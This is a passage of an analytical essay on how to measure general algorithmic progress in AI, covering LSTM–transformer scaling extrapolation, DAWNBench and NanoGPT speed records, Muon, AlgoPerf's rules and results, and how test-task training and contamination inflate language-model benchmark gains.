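The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics cards. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to the largest models of recent years means extrapolating over five or more orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in α greatly change the estimated gain. If the difference in α between the LSTM and the transformer were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed the same. This range includes 22,000, but it is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence.

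The central estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has also changed. Its abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the transformer's gain is much lower, at 7.2-fold with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and it hardly changes with scale. But their statistical model assumed that the transformer reduces loss by a fixed percentage, so it wasn't designed to detect a change in steepness.

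Poor tuning could also make the LSTM's curve look too flat. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version. But they acknowledge that they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. The divergence within the tested range is clear, but the extrapolation is too long to support the claim in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Gundlach and colleagues' paper shows "conclusively" that the usual model of algorithmic progress is wrong.

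The gains from other techniques can grow or shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence that the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute, with estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold at large scales, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume it stays twofold. It also cites a study in which filtering out poor training data helped at small scales but became harmful with enough compute.

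### Comparing tasks at the same point

A general method can show almost no gain in a small experiment. If researchers tested the transformer only on small tasks, they might conclude that it was specific to large language benchmarks. Small scale may also explain some of the weak transfer from ImageNet to small image datasets. An architecture that helps only with a lot of data and compute would look task-specific on those datasets, even if it would help on the same kind of image at a larger scale.

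To separate general from task-specific gains, researchers therefore need to fix the baseline, the scale and the target score. In the direct test of the ImageNet gain, they could train AlexNet with the same amount of compute on every dataset and use its score on each as the target for that dataset. They would then be comparing later networks with the same baseline at the same scale, using a target that is neither trivial nor out of reach. Repeating the test with ten and a hundred times as much compute would show whether the curves are parallel. If ImageNet's advantage over the other datasets disappeared at larger scales, it would be a mistake to count that advantage as task-specific.

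## Can a training-speed contest reward only general gains?

In a training-speed contest, entrants compete to reach the same score in the least time or at the lowest cost, which avoids some of the problems of comparing published results. Whether the winning methods are general depends on the rules. A contest on one dataset rewards any method that reaches the score sooner, whether or not it is general. AlgoPerf, a contest with eight or nine different tasks, excludes most task-specific methods, but its rules also exclude most of the techniques behind the 44-fold gain on ImageNet.

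### A race to one ImageNet score

DAWNBench ranked entries by the time and cost of training an image classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The results published by Stanford DAWN, the university group that ran the contest, include these entries:

| Date | Network and hardware | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ResNet-152, 4 graphics cards | 13 days 11 hours | $2,323.39 |
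| October 2017 | ResNet-152, 8 graphics cards | 10 days 4 hours | $1,112.64 |
| April 2018 | ResNet-50, Google TPU | 8 hours 53 minutes | $58.53 |
| April 2018 | AmoebaNet-D, Google TPU | 7 hours 29 minutes | $49.30 |
| September 2018 | ResNet-50, Google TPU | 2 hours 45 minutes | $12.60 |
| March 2020 | ResNet-50, one Alibaba machine | 22 minutes | $7.43 |

The organizers supplied both 2017 entries as starting points. The final cost is 313 times lower than the first entry's but only 150 times lower than the second's.

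Much of the fall in cost did not come from better learning methods. In spring 2018, Google trained ResNet-50 on the same hardware with two successive versions of TensorFlow, and the newer version cut the cost from $82 to $59. By September the cost on a TPU had fallen another 4.6-fold. Dividing cost by training time gives a price of about $6.59 an hour in April and $4.60 in September, so cheaper computing accounts for a factor of 1.4 and shorter training for a factor of 3.2.

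Architecture made a smaller difference. AmoebaNet-D, which came from an architecture search, cost 16% less to train than ResNet-50 in April. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) reports that it had this advantage on a single TPU machine but, unlike ResNet-50, couldn't scale to a large cluster.

The measured cost also depends on the prices used. *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (2018) puts the cost of a run on 128 graphics cards at about $40, while the official table lists $118. The contest used the cloud provider's standard prices, but spare capacity cost about a third as much.

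Training time fell much further than cost because entrants used more machines. The fastest run in Stanford DAWN's final ranking took 2 minutes and 38 seconds, over 5,500 times faster than the quicker of the 2017 entries. It cost $14.42, a 77-fold reduction.

### Small pictures first

One of the best-known tricks came from fast.ai, a small research lab. The team began training on pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, instead of the usual 224 × 224, and increased the size later (Howard, 2018, *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*). The number of operations in this kind of network is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so each small picture took about a third of the usual compute ((128 ÷ 224)² ≈ 0.33). The network can learn roughly what a dog looks like from small pictures, but it needs more detail to tell breeds apart. The last epochs used 288 × 288 pixels to raise the final accuracy.

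This method, called progressive resizing, requires images but isn't specific to ImageNet. MosaicML's documentation for a version of the method, *Progressive Image Resizing*, reports faster training of ResNets on ImageNet with negligible loss of accuracy, but warns that the effect depends on the dataset, the architecture and the task.

Fast.ai had first tried another trick, which slowly raises the learning rate to a very high level. On CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures, it cut the training time for 94% accuracy from the previous leader's little over an hour to about 15 minutes. On ImageNet, however, the team couldn't reach 93% with such high learning rates. The large saving didn't transfer, even though both tasks involve classifying photographs.

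Entrants also had a reason to tune their settings until a network only just passed 93%. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such networks did worse on new pictures. It used 2,864 photographs collected from Flickr, covering 886 of ImageNet's categories. A standard ResNet-50 reached 92.2% top-5 accuracy on them, and the contest networks reached between 91.3% and 92.6%.

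So the contest's winning models weren't closely fitted to the test pictures. But the new photographs showed the same kinds of objects, so we can't conclude that the training methods were general. Progressive resizing was also less reliable than the published times suggest. When Coleman and colleagues repeated fast.ai's entries five times each, two of the four versions each missed the target in one or two of its five runs.

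### The CIFAR-10 and NanoGPT records

DAWNBench also had a CIFAR-10 race, in which the time to reach 94% accuracy fell from 2 hours 31 minutes to 2 minutes 54 seconds. Petrik attributes this 52-fold speedup to a different architecture and eight newer graphics cards in place of one. Enthusiasts continued the race after the contest ended, and in 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan reached 94% in 3.29 seconds on a single card.

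One of Jordan's tricks was to alternate between each training picture and its mirror image from one epoch to the next. The usual method decides at random each time whether to mirror a picture, so a network may train on the same version several times in a row. In his tests, which included ImageNet, alternating did better than random mirroring wherever mirroring helped at all. The trick is therefore useful beyond CIFAR-10, but not for text.

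Jordan also started a race, based on a program called NanoGPT, to train a small language model to a fixed loss on web text. The time on eight graphics cards fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to about three minutes in early 2025. Some of the changes, such as eight-bit arithmetic that only recent chips support, depend on the set-up. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, point out two further problems with treating the record as general progress. Entrants can change the architecture and the optimizer together, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a gain, and the runs are so short that a method's advantage may not last in longer ones.

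### How a narrow race produced Muon

The most influential product of these races is Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and several other NanoGPT contestants introduced in 2024. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, treats each parameter separately. Muon instead works on a whole matrix of parameters. It starts from a running average of recent gradients, which are the directions that would reduce the error. If M is the matrix of these averages, Muon replaces it with

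O = M (MᵀM)^(−1/2)

Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength. In M, a few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary training step mostly follows those. The formula keeps the directions but gives them all the same strength, which lets the network also learn from the weaker ones. Calculating O exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which graphics cards do quickly.

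This formula isn't specific to text or pictures, and most neural networks consist largely of matrices. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a comparison on 17 tabular datasets in which Muon was the most consistent of the top optimizers, and another in which it reached much lower losses than AdamW when training models of physical systems.

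A narrow race can therefore produce a general method, as one would expect from the argument about fast feedback. But the speed record doesn't show which of its ingredients are general, so researchers had to test Muon on other tasks to find out whether it was. The race's short runs may also have favored Muon. In another comparison, cited by Kasimbeg and colleagues, it did best in short language-model training runs but fell behind two other optimizers in longer ones.

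### AlgoPerf's rules

AlgoPerf builds such tests into the contest. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues designed it for MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, and described it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). Entrants submit a training algorithm, and the organizers use it to train networks on several workloads. Each workload fixes the dataset, the model, the loss function and a target score. The first version had eight workloads, covering image classification, speech recognition, translation, medical scan reconstruction, and the prediction of molecular properties and ad clicks.

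The submitted code can do only four things:

- set up the optimizer before training
- update the model's parameters at each step
- choose which training examples go into each batch
- set the number of examples per batch

The organizers' code does everything else. Entrants may reorder or filter the training examples but can't add a new way of distorting pictures. They can make dropout stronger or weaker where the model already has it but can't add it elsewhere. The rules also forbid faster low-level software. Dahl and colleagues' rule of thumb is that anything one could apply to a generic workload belongs to the training algorithm. Progressive resizing would presumably fail this test because it needs images.

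Code could still recognize a workload, for instance from the dimensions of the model's matrices, and look up settings its developers found in advance. The rules ban this, and a jury can disqualify entries that violate the spirit of the contest. Entrants may set only the batch size separately for each workload, because algorithms differ in how much memory they use.

Dahl and colleagues included several workloads partly because tiny changes to a model can reverse the ranking of optimizers, so a single test can mislead. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with AdamW and with Nesterov, an older optimizer. Nesterov had the lower error rate, 3.8% against 4.1%. They then made one layer of the network scan the picture in steps of one position instead of two. Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's hardly changed, at 4.2%. When they raised Nesterov's learning rate gradually at the start of training,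 its error fell back to 3.8%, which put it ahead again.

To set the targets, they tuned four standard optimizers, trying 200 combinations of settings for each. For each workload, they ran the best combination 20 more times and used the median result as the target. This makes the targets difficult but reachable, and less dependent on lucky runs.

### Held-out variants

The eight workloads were public, so entrants could have tuned their algorithms to them. To discourage this, Dahl and colleagues designed three variants of each workload. A variant might change the activation function, or the type or position of the normalization layers. The organizers randomly chose which variants to test after entrants had submitted their final code.

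To get credit for a workload, an algorithm had to reach the target on both the original and its held-out variant, and finish each within four times the fastest entry's time. Success on the variant earned no additional points.

This happened to one version of Schedule-Free AdamW in the first competition. The fastest entry trained the original molecule model and a variant with altered layers in 12% of the allowed time each. The Schedule-Free AdamW version took 29% on the original, which was fast enough, but 61% on the variant, so it received no credit for molecules.

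The variants use the same data and nearly the same model as the original workloads, so an algorithm that passes them might still fail on a kind of task that none of the workloads resemble.

### Scoring by performance profiles

Averaging the training times would give too much weight to the slowest workloads, and it isn't obvious how to count a run that never reaches its target. AlgoPerf uses performance profiles instead. For each workload, the organizers divide an entry's time by the fastest entry's time to get a ratio r. The profile ρ(τ) is the share of workloads on which r is at most τ. The final score is the average height of the profile between τ = 1 and τ = 4:

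score = (1 ÷ 3) × ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ

Suppose two algorithms compete on three workloads (the times are invented):

| Workload | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | A's ratio | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Speech | 50 minutes | 75 minutes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Translation | misses the target | 100 minutes | none | 1 |

A's profile is 2/3 throughout, so its score is 0.67. B's profile is 1/3 up to τ = 1.5 and 1 from there on, so its score is (0.5 × 1/3 + 2.5 × 1) ÷ 3, or 0.89. B wins, although A is faster on two of the three workloads. If B then failed the held-out variant for speech, it would lose its credit for that workload and its score would drop to 0.61, so A would win.

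The same calculation can be done one workload at a time. On each workload, let r be the entry's time divided by the fastest entry's time. The entry earns a credit of (4 − r) ÷ 3, or zero if it fails or r is above 4, and its score is the average credit across workloads.

Because the ratios depend on who else enters, a score of 0.6 in one year and 0.7 in another doesn't mean algorithms have improved. Dahl and colleagues recommend measuring progress over time by comparing the winners' actual training times.

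### The 2025 results

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the results of the first competition, which had 18 submissions from 10 teams. In the external-tuning track, each algorithm could try five combinations of settings on every workload, and only the fastest successful one counted. Distributed Shampoo, from Meta, won with a score of 0.78. Like Muon, it takes account of how the parameters in a matrix relate to one another. The credits below follow from its published times:

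| Workload | Time relative to the fastest entry | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement clicks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Speech, DeepSpeech model | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Speech, Conformer model | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Medical scans | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Molecules | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Translation | 2.42 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | missed the target | 0 |

Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight workloads and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation. It won because it was close to the fastest on most of the others. Five submissions were each fastest on at least one workload.

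On average, Shampoo took about 28% less time to train models than the baseline, a carefully tuned relative of AdamW called NAdamW. That is a 1.39-fold speedup. The calculation counts a missed target as if the entry had reached it just after the time limit, so it can overstate the speed of unreliable algorithms. One entry ranked third by average speedup despite getting credit for only four workloads.

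The self-tuning track allowed no separate tuning trials, so an algorithm had to use the same settings for every workload or adjust them during the timed run. Only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the track's baseline, by about 8%. AdamW usually needs a schedule for lowering the learning rate, and that schedule depends on how long training will last. The schedule-free version averages the parameters over time instead, so the user doesn't have to choose the length of training in advance.

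That self-tuned entry would have come eighth in the external-tuning track. That track's baseline had five attempts at each workload, but the self-tuned entry was still about 10% faster on the seven workloads that both completed.

### Does AlgoPerf still use held-out variants?

The held-out variants voided seven results in the external-tuning track and two in the self-tuning track, but had little effect on the rankings. Without them, only two entries in the external-tuning track would have changed places, and neither was near the top. Scoring the competition had taken about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics cards each, and designing the variants had taken a lot of work. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the variants with one or two new workloads.

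The variants may still have been necessary despite their small effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge that entrants knew about them in advance and may have avoided fragile methods for that reason. Entrants can also tune their algorithms to any workload they know will be in the contest, so a new but known workload tests something different from a secret one.

The newest version appears to have dropped the held-out variants. In their 2026 report, Kasimbeg and colleagues calculate scores from the base workloads alone and don't mention the variants. They also describe a ninth workload, a language model trained on web text. The contest now seems to limit task-specific tuning through its narrow interface, the variety of its workloads and, in the self-tuning track, the requirement that one configuration work for all of them.

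### The 2026 results

The 2026 report covers 13 submissions to the self-tuning track. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, with a score of 0.57, but reached the target on only six of the nine workloads.

Second place went to an entry based on AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. The entry phased in the slower average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The slower average therefore had almost no effect, and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that used AdEMAMix properly came twelfth. It reached the language model's target in 27% of the allowed time, compared with 38% for the second-placed entry, but met only two other targets. On a language benchmark alone, AdEMAMix would have looked like clear progress over AdamW.

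The better of two Muon entries came sixth. It reached only four targets but was the fastest on two of those four workloads, the ones for molecules and advertisement clicks. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, it rose to fourth, and at 12% it was first. The winning entry, Schedule-Free AdamW, dropped to third at 10%, and the proper version of AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second.

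Muon had come close to several targets without reaching them, which earns no credit under the official scoring. But making every target 10% easier doesn't make every workload easier by the same amount. The NAdamW baseline reached the easier target for advertisement clicks in 5% of its original time, but needed 75% for the language model. The relaxed ranking therefore measures early progress on some workloads and nearly complete training on others.

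None of the 13 entries reached the target for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and only one had done so reliably in 2025. Researchers have probably practiced on this workload more than any other, and Kasimbeg and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the settings used to choose its target may have suited it unusually well as a result. If so, years of tuning on ImageNet produced a result that general-purpose algorithms can't easily match. Six of the entries came close, however, and reached the target once it was 10% easier.

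### What one setting for every task costs

Kasimbeg and colleagues also measured how much speed an optimizer loses if it must use the same settings on every workload. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimizers on all nine workloads. Speed here is the time allowed divided by the time needed to reach the target, so 1 means finishing exactly at the limit. For runs that had not reached the target, they estimated the finishing time and counted the speed as zero if that estimate was more than twice the limit.

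| Optimizer | Average speed with the best settings for each workload | Average speed with the best shared settings | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon is about 30% faster than NAdamW when each workload has its own settings, but slightly slower when all workloads share the same settings. Whether Muon improves on NAdamW therefore depends on whether users have the resources to tune it for their own task.

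For Muon, tuning to each workload more than doubles the average speed. Most research papers report results after tuning, so part of the gain they attribute to an algorithm comes from tuning that someone would have to repeat on every new task. The table probably overstates the benefit of tuning to each workload somewhat. The best of 100 results on a single workload is partly luck, and some optimizers have more settings to tune, which makes a good combination harder to find in 100 tries.

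The learning rate caused much of the difficulty. For NAdamW, the best learning rates for the two speech models hardly overlapped, although both were trained on the same recordings. Differences in settings also account for most of the gap between the two Muon entries, which scored 0.42 and 0.28. The stronger entry's code scored only 0.31 with the weaker entry's settings.

Even the shared settings in the table weren't tested on new tasks, because the researchers chose them using the same nine workloads. Medapati, Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025), in *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, ran a stricter test. They trained eight AlgoPerf workloads with 200 combinations of settings for NAdamW. Then they left out one workload, used the other seven to choose a list of five combinations, and tried those five on the one left out. They repeated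 this for every workload, and the lists worked on seven of the eight.

On most workloads, searching Medapati and colleagues' lists for good settings was more than three times as efficient as a random search. An earlier list that other researchers had compiled from small training problems didn't work on any of the workloads Medapati and colleagues tried. So knowledge about tuning can transfer to new tasks, but lessons from small problems may not transfer to realistic ones.

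### Why 1.4-fold and 44-fold aren't comparable

Shampoo's 1.39-fold speedup and the 44-fold gain on ImageNet measure almost entirely different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that only a small part of the ImageNet gain was general.

Hernandez and Brown changed the architecture and kept most of the training algorithm the same. They trained AlexNet and all the other networks they ran themselves with the same ordinary form of gradient descent and the same batch size. AlgoPerf instead keeps each architecture fixed and changes the training algorithm. The five techniques that Hernandez and Brown credit for the 44-fold gain all change the model, so AlgoPerf's rules would forbid them, including general ones such as residual connections. The rules also exclude better training data.

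The baselines and units differ too. The 44-fold gain is relative to a method from 2012 and accumulated over seven years, while AlgoPerf's entrants had to beat a recent optimizer that its organizers had tuned extensively. AlgoPerf also measures time on fixed hardware instead of counting operations. This puts Muon at a disadvantage because it does extra calculations at every step. On the advertising workload, each step of one Muon entry took almost twice as long as a step of the NAdamW baseline.

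Keeping the models fixed may also favor older optimizers. Dahl and colleagues note that it would be unsurprising if Adam, on which AdamW is based, worked especially well on architectures that people developed using it. A new optimizer might make a different architecture practical, but AlgoPerf can't measure that gain.

A contest could include architecture by letting entrants change the model, as long as they used the same design for every task. The organizers would have to decide how much adaptation to allow, because pictures, sound and molecules need different input layers. They could draw some of the tasks after entrants had submitted their designs, as AlgoPerf once did with its variants, but use new datasets instead of slightly altered versions of known ones. A design that needed less compute than AlexNet or an LSTM on those tasks would be much better evidence of general progress than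 a record on any one of them.

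## How much of a language model's benchmark gain comes from training for the test?

AlgoPerf fixes the training data, but developers of language models choose their own and can pick data that resembles a benchmark's questions. A model trained on such data can reach a given score with less compute without learning more efficiently in general. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) fine-tuned 56 language models on the same task-relevant data for two popular benchmarks. Newer models had scored much higher than older ones at equal compute, but the fine-tuning removed this difference.

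### Cheaper routes to a score

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

Either stage can prepare a model for a benchmark without including any of its questions. MMLU, for example, tests knowledge of many subjects with four-option multiple-choice questions. A model that has seen thousands of other multiple-choice questions has learned to answer with a letter from A to D, which a model trained on ordinary web pages may not do reliably.

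Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task." Some developers add questions and instructions to the pretraining text, as Alibaba did for its Qwen models. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mix of data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing which mixes raised benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. The researchers rank documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, train a simple classifier to recognize the top tenth, and keep the 10% of the text that the classifier scores highest.

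Developers can also have a model write the training data. Microsoft's Phi models are small models trained heavily on such synthetic text. The first, phi-1 (2023), had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained to program on filtered web pages and on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved about half the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, a very good score for its size. But phi-1's training compute doesn't include the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.5.

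Distillation raises the same accounting problem, since DistilBERT's more than thirtyfold gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT. One way to count the larger model, or teacher, is to divide its cost among the models that learn from it:

compute per student = student's own compute + (teacher's compute ÷ number of students)

If BERT's compute is 100 and DistilBERT's is 3, the first student costs 103 in total, slightly more than BERT alone. With ten students the cost is 13 each, a 7.7-fold gain, and with a hundred it is 4 each, a 25-fold gain. (This leaves out the cost of running the teacher.)

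The usual formula for effective compute also doesn't work for distillation. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but doesn't let a developer use its largest compute budget to reach higher ones. A thirtyfold gain from distillation is therefore not equivalent to having 30 times as much compute for the most advanced models.

Preparing data can also take a lot of compute. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) argues that projects that devote much of their compute to data can match strong open models with substantially less training compute. A measurement that counts only the final training run includes this saving but leaves out the compute used to prepare the data, just as it leaves out the compute used for EfficientNet's architecture search.

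### Contamination is a different problem

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, leak into the training data, where the model can memorize the answers. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, warn that outsiders usually can't measure contamination because they don't have the training data. Of 30 models whose documentation they examined, only 9 had public overlap statistics or openly licensed training data.

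Developers can search their training data for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of check can find a copied algebra problem, but it isn't designed to flag ten thousand new problems in the same style.

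Training on such problems is test-task training, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider acceptable or at least unavoidable. They give every model the same large amount of it rather than trying to detect it.

### Giving every model the same practice

The 56 models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have been through pretraining but not fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention test-like pretraining data at around that time. Then they fitted this formula:

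accuracy = r + α × max(0, ln(compute) − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from random guessing, and c is the logarithm of the compute at which models start to exceed it. Above that point, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, at equal compute.

The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. By the usual measure, newer models were considerably more efficient.

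Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model was trained on the data three times. This took very little compute, since three passes over the mathematics data come to about 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of the two trillion used to pretrain Llama 2.

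The published version of the paper gives these leads for newer models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Lead before fine-tuning | Difference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense), as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last column gives the size of the difference, whichever group was ahead. None of these remaining differences is statistically significant. Older models improved much more than newer ones, often from random guessing to well above it, which suggests that the newer models had already received similar training.

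The bottom two rows come from a test of whether contamination could explain the lead. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model isn't shown a list of options and the answer it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, which suggests that contamination doesn't explain the lead. Newer models also lost their lead on MMLU in the cloze format, so the lead reflected skill at multiple choice and isn't clear evidence of greater knowledge.

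The researchers also reproduced the newer models' lead by fine-tuning the larger of the older models and comparing them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. A further round of fine-tuning for both groups removed the difference again.

### How large is this as an efficiency gain?

The formula converts a lead in accuracy into compute. A newer model with a lead of θ matches an older one that used e^(θ/α) times as much compute. Suppose that tenfold more compute adds 15 points on MMLU (an invented figure). A lead of 7.3 points is then equivalent to 10^(7.3/15), or about 3.1, times as much compute, and a lead of 0.5 points to only 1.08 times as much.

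The effect can be much larger near the bottom of the scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped at several points while fine-tuning the older models and estimated how much pretraining compute a model needed to start beating random guessing on MMLU:

| Practice questions | Pretraining compute needed (FLOP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 2.3 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 12 |
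| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 23 |

If the target score were "better than guessing on MMLU", training on 64,000 practice questions would count as a 23-fold efficiency gain, even though the architecture and the pretraining method stayed the same. The smoother learning-rate schedule had a similar effect on image networks when the target was AlexNet's score.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared the best scores at each level of compute for models released before and after November 2023. They measured progress as the area between the two curves. When all the models were given the same preparation for the test, this area shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, so about five-sixths of the apparent progress on these benchmarks was due to differences in preparation.

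### What the adjustment misses

The method separates the two kinds of gain by giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. If newer models lead because they learn more efficiently in general, they should stay ahead after this training. If they lead only because they had already trained for the task, older models should catch up. The comparison works only if task-specific training has diminishing returns and every model gets enough of it. Older models did catch up, which suggests that both conditions held, at least on MMLU and GSM8K.

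On harder benchmarks, practice didn't always eliminate the lead. The lead vanished on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. One explanation is that the practice didn't match the test well enough. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. Removing six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question reduced the remaining lead from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. The smaller lead could still be real, and some of it may reflect general progress.

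The adjustment can also remove real differences in skill. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as the format of the test. If so, two models can end up equal because both have learned the same skill, even though one had learned it earlier from better pretraining data. The cloze experiments are stronger evidence on this point because they change only the format, with no further training.

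Comparing scores at equal compute can also miss general progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train. But Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and Llama 2 70B on fewer than 30. Developers train small models for this long because they are cheaper to run, even though a larger model would make better use of the training compute. If Llama 3 8B matches the older model despite this less efficient use of compute, its training method or data may have improved.

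### Tests on later models

Two studies from 2026 extend the result. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They then measured how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). Fine-tuning raised average agreement from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ordered a typical pair of models the same way about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

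If unequal practice had been a minor factor, making it equal would hardly have changed the rankings. But the study didn't compare older and newer models at equal compute, so it supports the explanation but doesn't replicate the main result. Two of its three researchers also worked on the original study.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied models trained to reason through mathematics problems. They fault the original adjustment because its result depends on the practice data. When they fine-tuned one small model on different collections of reasoning examples, its score on a set of 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points.

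Their alternative needs only one problem with a known answer. The model first practices on that problem and gets a reward for solving it. It then answers each benchmark question many times without seeing the correct answer, and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. To check that the model wasn't just fitting those particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained on half of the benchmark and tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

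Models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had published scores averaging 27 points above the base model's. The gap almost disappeared after every model went through Wang and Heckel's procedure. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, was an exception and kept its lead. So at least some of the gain from distillation isn't due to familiarity with the test.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But their adjustment is a form of reinforcement learning, as was the training behind many of the fine-tuned models, so it may have taught the base model the same skill with less training. The result shows that the skill is easy to acquire, but the skill could still be reasoning.

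Neither study covers the most capable models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters in the first study and about 7 billion in the second. Outsiders can't freely retrain models whose parameters are secret.

### How much of the progress is better data?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Qwen3 is far more capable than Llama 2, though the two have nearly the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages, while Qwen3 learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who takes an exam unprepared, and Qwen3 to one whose parents have drilled them for it since birth.

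Developers also spend heavily on data for this kind of training. Millidge estimates that the data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each take in about a billion dollars a year, mostly from AI laboratories. Some of that money pays doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers. The spending shows that laboratories value the data, but not how much compute the data saves. Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence.

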